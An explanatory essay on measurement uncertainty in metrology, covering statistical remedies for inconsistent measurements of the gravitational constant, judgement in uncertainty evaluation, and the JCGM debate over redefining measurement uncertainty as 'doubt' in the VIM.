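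A random-effects model adds a term instead of multiplying the stated uncertainties. It assumes that each result is *G* plus two errors, one particular to that experiment and one whose standard deviation is the stated uncertainty *u*. The first error comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation *τ*, the dark uncertainty, so each result has a variance of *u*² + *τ*². A common version of the model gives a *τ* of 0.00056 and a *G* of 6.67399 ± 0.00025.

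The two approaches weight the experiments very differently. The most precise result has a stated uncertainty of 0.000078 and the least precise 0.00099. Multiplying both uncertainties by 3.9 leaves the most precise result with 161 times the weight of the least precise, but adding *τ*² to both variances reduces that ratio to 4. Multiplying therefore preserves the relative precision that the experimenters stated, while the random-effects model largely overrides it.

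Merkatas and colleagues object that both approaches penalise results near the average as heavily as those far from it. Their model assigns each result a mixture of several "shades" of dark uncertainty, and gives a value of 6.67408 ± 0.00024. This seems a more reasonable way to treat results near the average, but it assumes that they are the trustworthy ones. If most experiments shared an error, the outliers might be closer to the true value.

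Testing these remedies is difficult because nobody knows the true value of *G*. Statisticians can simulate data with a known answer, but they then have to assume how the hidden errors behave. Taylor (1982), in *Numerical Comparisons of Several Algorithms for Treating Inconsistent Data*, compared such methods on the physical constants. A comparison on real data shows how much the answers differ, but not which is closest to the truth. Merkatas and colleagues leave out one result at a time and choose the number of shades that best predicts it from the other 15. This fairly tests how well a model predicts the next experiment, but it would not reveal an error common to all 16 results.

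The 2026 result is too uncertain to serve as a test. It lies within about one combined standard uncertainty of the CODATA value, the random-effects value and the value from the shades model. It would agree with the weighted average even if nobody had enlarged the uncertainties.

Kumar's test is more sensitive because it uses the four separate NIST values with their smaller uncertainties. Kumar leaves the BIPM's 2014 result out of the older data, since it came from the same balance, and finds that the remaining 15 results need their stated uncertainties multiplied by about 3. With the stated uncertainties, the four NIST values have a probability of about 1 in 80 million. Applying the factor to both the old and new uncertainties raises the probability to 38 percent. If the factor applies only to the old average, the four values remain very unlikely, mostly because they disagree with one another.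 The factor therefore accounts for the four values only if the new experiment understated its uncertainties as much as the older ones did. If this pattern continues, Kumar expects the next independent measurement to miss the old average by about three times its stated uncertainty.

All these remedies require several results for the same quantity, and a laboratory that issues one certificate has only its own result. It can still take part in a comparison with other laboratories and use the results. In the example of the ten laboratories, it would then state a standard uncertainty of 1.0 mg instead of 0.61 mg, although it could not say where the extra error comes from.

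## Whose doubt a measurement certificate reports

The customer's certificate gives the object's mass as 2.4 mg above 100 g, with a standard uncertainty of 0.61 mg. Nine tenths of the variance comes from a rectangular distribution that a technician chose for the balance's offset. A colleague with long experience of this model of balance might have chosen a triangular distribution and reported 0.45 mg, so whether the customer accepts the object could depend on which of them was on duty.

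People can base decisions on their own degrees of belief, but a certificate goes to customers who may not share those beliefs and cannot question the person who holds them. The laboratory may also have an interest in reporting a small uncertainty, since that attracts demanding customers. D'Agostini values the imagined bet because it forces people to assess their probabilities honestly, but a technician filling in a certificate has no money at stake.

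A laboratory can reduce the problem by showing where it has used judgement. If the certificate lists 0.19 mg for the scatter and a rectangular distribution within ±1 mg for the offset, a customer who knows the model well can substitute another distribution and recalculate. Most customers will just use the total, so its meaning should match their interpretation. Cox and O'Hagan (2022), in *Meaningful expression of uncertainty in measurement*, distinguish between uncertainty as information for the person who receives a result and as an input to further calculations. They propose a "characteristic uncertainty", chosen so that the median plus or minus twice its value is a 95 percent interval. For the balance it is 0.53 mg, because doubling the standard uncertainty of 0.61 mg gives too wide an interval.

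The characteristic uncertainty also exists for three readings, where Supplement 1 gives no standard uncertainty. But Bich (2022), in *The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, WG1*, lists two unsolved problems with the characteristic uncertainty. It is unclear how it behaves when a laboratory passes it through a measurement model, and it has no plausible counterpart to covariance. A customer who adds up two weights calibrated on the same balance needs the covariance.

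### Narrowing and checking opinions

Shared evidence can bring different opinions together. Suppose one technician starts with the rectangular distribution and another with the triangular, so their standard uncertainties for the offset are 0.58 and 0.41 mg. They then calibrate the balance with an object of known mass, and the readings alone give an offset of +0.4 mg with a standard uncertainty of 0.21 mg. The first technician now estimates the offset at 0.40 ± 0.21 mg and the second at 0.33 ± 0.19 mg, a difference few customers would care about. This doesn't help when nobody can do the calibration, for example because the error comes from terms in a theory that nobody has calculated.

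In such cases metrologists can at least collect opinions in a disciplined way, which statisticians call expert elicitation. O'Hagan recommended it to metrologists in 2014. A facilitator might ask the technician to name a size, ignoring the sign, that the offset is as likely to exceed as not. If the answer is 0.3 mg, the triangular distribution fits well, because half its probability lies beyond 0.29 mg. Half the rectangular distribution's probability lies beyond 0.5 mg. The facilitator then explains that, under the triangular distribution, one balance in a hundred is off by more than 0.9 mg. If the technician remembers three such balances among sixty, they should reconsider the first answer.

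Elicitation thus turns "seldom near the limits" into a number, which maximum entropy could not do. In the procedure that O'Hagan helped to develop, several experts write down their judgements separately and then discuss their differences. They then agree on a distribution that an impartial observer of the discussion could reasonably adopt. This distribution may not match any one expert's beliefs, but the experts have had to defend it to one another, and a written record gives their reasons.

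A facilitator can also test the experts on questions with known answers. Suppose a technician gives 90 percent intervals for the offsets of 20 balances that a better laboratory has already calibrated. About two intervals should miss. If the technician's stated probabilities were right, six or more would miss in only about one test in a hundred, so six misses would be a good reason to widen the technician's other intervals. Frequentists could accept this test because it counts how often the intervals are right. However, success with balances is weak evidence that the technician can judge an error in a theory.

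### Judgement in Type A evaluations

Judgement also enters when a laboratory has repeated readings, as Bich (2021) argues in *Measurement uncertainty*. The standard deviation of ten readings describes how the balance behaves. To turn it into an uncertainty, which describes a belief about the mass, someone has to decide whether the readings are independent and how far to trust so few of them. Bich writes that if the standard deviation and the uncertainty were the same, a small sample would give an uncertain uncertainty, "a very strange beast".

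Every uncertainty involves some opinion, but the amount varies. Two people with the same records of a balance's scatter will usually arrive at similar figures, but their figures may differ by 40 percent when they work from the same bounds for its offset.

Bich also describes how calibration laboratories usually work. Most take only two or three readings, mainly to check that the instrument is behaving normally, and take their estimate of the scatter from earlier, much longer tests. The uncertainty on the certificate is usually a fixed value, the laboratory's declared capability for that kind of measurement. In an accredited laboratory, outside assessors review this value. The certificate therefore reports the institution's settled view, which no longer depends much on which technician was on duty. Institutions can be overconfident too, as the comparisons between national laboratories showed.

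### Why error still matters

A customer wants to know about the object, not only about the laboratory's beliefs. The philosophers Nadine de Courtenay and Fabien Grégis argued in 2017 that metrology still needs the concepts of accuracy and error. Suppose a much better laboratory later finds that the object's mass is 4.9 mg above 100 g. If the first certificate reported only what the first laboratory believed, it contained nothing false. But the customer would complain that the result was wrong by 2.5 mg, which is a statement about error.

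In an annex to the GUM, the JCGM calls error and the true value unknowable, and presents uncertainty as a way to avoid relying on them. Bich replies that the mathematics of estimation relies on both, and he knows of no working alternative. For example, Gauss's argument for reporting the mean is about the average squared error, and that error is the distance from the true value. (Gauss admitted that the choice of the squared error was arbitrary.)

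Bich blames the distrust of true values partly on a misreading of the physicist Percy Bridgman. In 1927 Bridgman argued that a concept means nothing more than the operations used to measure it. On this view, length measured with a rod and length measured with light are strictly different concepts, and nobody can describe the operations completely. Some metrologists concluded that a measurand has no single true value, only a set of values consistent with its definition. Bich finds it odd to replace one true value with a set of them.

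### Uncertainty as doubt

These disagreements were sharpest over the definition of measurement uncertainty. The GUM says that "uncertainty", in its broadest sense, means doubt, but it formally defines measurement uncertainty as a parameter that characterises the dispersion of the values that could reasonably be attributed to the measurand. The JCGM also publishes a dictionary of terms, the International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM), whose third edition has a similar definition.

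The rival definition grew out of a 1999 beginner's guide by Stephanie Bell of Britain's National Physical Laboratory. Inspired by Bell, Possolo (2015) defined measurement uncertainty in *Simple Guide for Evaluating and Expressing the Uncertainty of NIST Measurement Results* as the doubt about the measurand's true value that remains after a measurement. The JCGM used this wording in GUM-1, the 2023 introduction to its suite of documents. For the VIM's fourth edition, according to a JCGM background note, it proposed "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement". The drafters dropped the word "true" because they considered it redundant. A note to the definition adds that a probability distribution can fully describe the doubt.

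Bich (2025), in *Measurement uncertainty*, gives two main reasons for the change. The first is that the old definition is too close to that of standard uncertainty, so one word refers to both a concept and one way of expressing it. Under the new definition, the laboratory's uncertainty is its doubt about the mass, which it can express as a distribution, a standard uncertainty of 0.61 mg or an interval of ±1.06 mg.

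The second reason is that a single parameter cannot always describe the uncertainty. A laboratory that measures several quantities at once also needs covariances. An analyst identifying a piece of metal may be 90 percent sure that it is one alloy and 10 percent sure that it is another. This doubt has a probability distribution but no standard deviation, because alloys are not numbers. Metrologists call such a task an examination, and many now want the vocabulary to cover it.

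Bich accepts that the definition makes uncertainty subjective. He writes that doubt "is in the experimenter's mind" and rests solidly, but not exclusively, on objective data. He calls complete objectivity in science "gibberish". He also stresses that the doubt is about the measurand, not the estimate, a point on which Bayesians and frequentists disagree.

*Measurement uncertainty redefined* (Possolo, 2025) traces the main motive for the new definition to Michael Thompson's 2011 critical review of the old one. It also discusses the worry that words such as "doubt" make measurement look bad, especially in laboratory medicine. A patient who learns that the laboratory has doubts about a blood test may well misunderstand. However, "uncertainty" carries some of the same risk, and laboratories have used that word for decades.

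### The case against "doubt"

In *What is measurement uncertainty?*, Mari, Brown and colleagues (2025), six metrologists from the JCGM group that writes the VIM, reply in their own names. They object that doubt is a psychological entity, while a parameter is a mathematical one, and ask whether any metrologist would want to replace a list of standard deviations with a list of doubts. They accept that Type B evaluations use degrees of belief, but say this concerns how a laboratory evaluates an uncertainty, not what an uncertainty is.

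The distinction is fair, but the certificate still involves belief. If an uncertainty is the standard deviation of a distribution, someone has to say what the distribution describes. The GUM says that the distribution for the balance's offset describes a state of knowledge, and calling the 0.58 mg a mathematical entity does not change that.

A stronger argument for the old wording rests on the word "reasonably". If uncertainty is simply the doubt that remains, a careless technician who has almost no doubt about a result really does have a small uncertainty. Under the GUM's definition, a customer can object that the technician ignored values that could reasonably be attributed to the mass, and therefore understated the uncertainty. Supporters of the new wording could answer this argument by asking for the doubt of a well-informed and impartial person, as O'Hagan's procedure does, but the proposed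 definition contains no such condition.

Mari and colleagues also object to defining uncertainty through the true value. They read the GUM's definition as concerning measured values, which people choose and therefore know, and the new one as concerning a truth that people generally do not know. They want a definition that people can use whether or not they believe in true values, and they think the GUM's wording has served that purpose for thirty years. They do not themselves deny that true values exist. Dropping the word "true" from the proposal does not satisfy them, because "the value of the measurand" still implies that there is exactly one value.

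They conclude that the JCGM should widen the old definition instead of replacing it. They agree with Bich that "parameter" is too narrow, and suggest "mathematical entity", which would include whole distributions and covariances. One of their two proposed definitions describes uncertainty as a mathematical entity that conveys information on the doubt about the validity of the measured value. The two sides are therefore closer than they seem, because both recognise a doubt and a mathematical expression of it. They disagree about which of the two should be called "uncertainty".

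### Measurands without a single value

The dispute over true values has more substance when the measurand is loosely defined. An object of about 100 g can be treated as having a single mass at the level of a milligram, but the thickness of a metal sheet varies from place to place. Mari and colleagues point out that most everyday measurands are like the sheet's thickness, and that the GUM allows for this with an "intrinsic" uncertainty, which the VIM calls definitional uncertainty. They argue that the new definition would be narrower than the old one because it would apply only to measurands with a unique value.

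Bich's answer, which he finds in the GUM, is to define two measurands, each with a single value, such as the sheet's average thickness and the spread around that average. Suppose a laboratory measures a sheet at 25 randomly chosen places with a very accurate instrument and gets an average of 1.000 mm and a standard deviation of 0.010 mm. The standard uncertainty of the average thickness is 0.010/√25, or 0.002 mm. If the measurand is just "the thickness", a metrologist who follows Mari and colleagues could report 1.000 mm with an uncertainty of about 0.010 mm.

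Both reports are correct. A customer who wants to calculate the weight of the whole sheet needs the 0.002 mm, and one who will cut a small disc from an unknown place needs the 0.010 mm. Bich's method has the advantage of making the laboratory state which quantity it measured. But the 25 readings quantify definitional uncertainty here, so he goes too far when he says that no known tools can. His claim is more convincing when nobody can sample the possibilities, for example when a procedure does not specify some condition that may affect the result.

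Bich also calls the VIM inconsistent because it treats fundamental constants as having essentially one true value and other measurands as having a set of true values. A strict follower of Bridgman would give the mass of the electron several values too, one for each method of measuring it. Bich prefers to treat every measurand as having essentially one true value, and to define it more carefully when that fails.

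### What laboratories would do differently

Bich told metrologists that the new definition would have "no impact whatsoever on current laboratory practice". Laboratories would go on using standard uncertainties, intervals and covariances, with their definitions unchanged. The balance's certificate would still give 0.61 mg, as it would under the definitions that Mari and colleagues prefer.

The wording might have some effect in the longer run. Bich thinks a standard uncertainty describes a state of mind, and he uses this to defend the small-sample formula that metrologists rejected with the 2014 draft. A definition based on doubt would give supporters of that formula another argument and make it harder to describe the 95 percent on a certificate as a success rate. The proposal contains neither change, so Bich's "no impact" is accurate for the definition alone.

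### The webinar and the vote

The JCGM's two working groups, one for the GUM and one for the VIM, took several years to reach a decision. In 2021 the GUM group began to develop the new definition, while the VIM group circulated a draft that kept "parameter". Replying to comments on that draft, the VIM group said it treated uncertainty "in a quantitative sense only", according to a BIPM document. But NIST credits the group's convenor, Charles Ehrlich, with the idea that the distribution for a measurand expresses how well someone believes they know its true value.

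JCGM's *27th Meeting* (2025) reports slow progress towards a consensus. The committee decided to hold a webinar to promote acceptance of the new definition, and worried that the VIM could lose credibility if the next draft attracted many negative comments. According to the webinar's background note, both groups had agreed on the definition. According to the minutes of the JCGM's January 2026 meeting, however, they had agreed on ten related entries but not on measurement uncertainty itself.

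The webinar took place on 2 July 2025 and drew about 900 people. About 450 answered two questions, and two thirds of them favoured the new definition. Half also said they needed more justification before they could form an opinion. At most a third opposed the definition, so many of those who wanted more justification must also have favoured it. The minutes suggest that the questions confused some people, and the chair had told the audience that this was not a formal vote. The answers show that many metrologists were open to the change, but are weak evidence of settled support.

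Many members of the VIM group thought that the webinar had not presented all sides evenly, which led to the paper by Mari and colleagues. Work on further information for metrologists went slowly, and the group did not want to hold up the whole vocabulary, so it kept the old definition and left the definition of uncertainty in examinations unchanged.

In January 2026, the JCGM agreed to send the draft to its member organisations for a six-month vote. It would consider only editorial comments and save technical ones for a future edition, so members could not use the vote to restore "doubt". ISO and IEC, the two standards bodies among the JCGM's members, held their ballot from 21 April to 14 July. No result appears to have been published by early December 2026, and the JCGM's next meeting is on 22 January 2027.

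The draft is also neutral on true values. In its introduction, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* explains that it defines terms such as error and accuracy by comparison with a reference value, and that a true value is one kind of reference value. If the members approve the draft, the JCGM will have two definitions of measurement uncertainty in force, as a parameter in the VIM and as a doubt in GUM-1.
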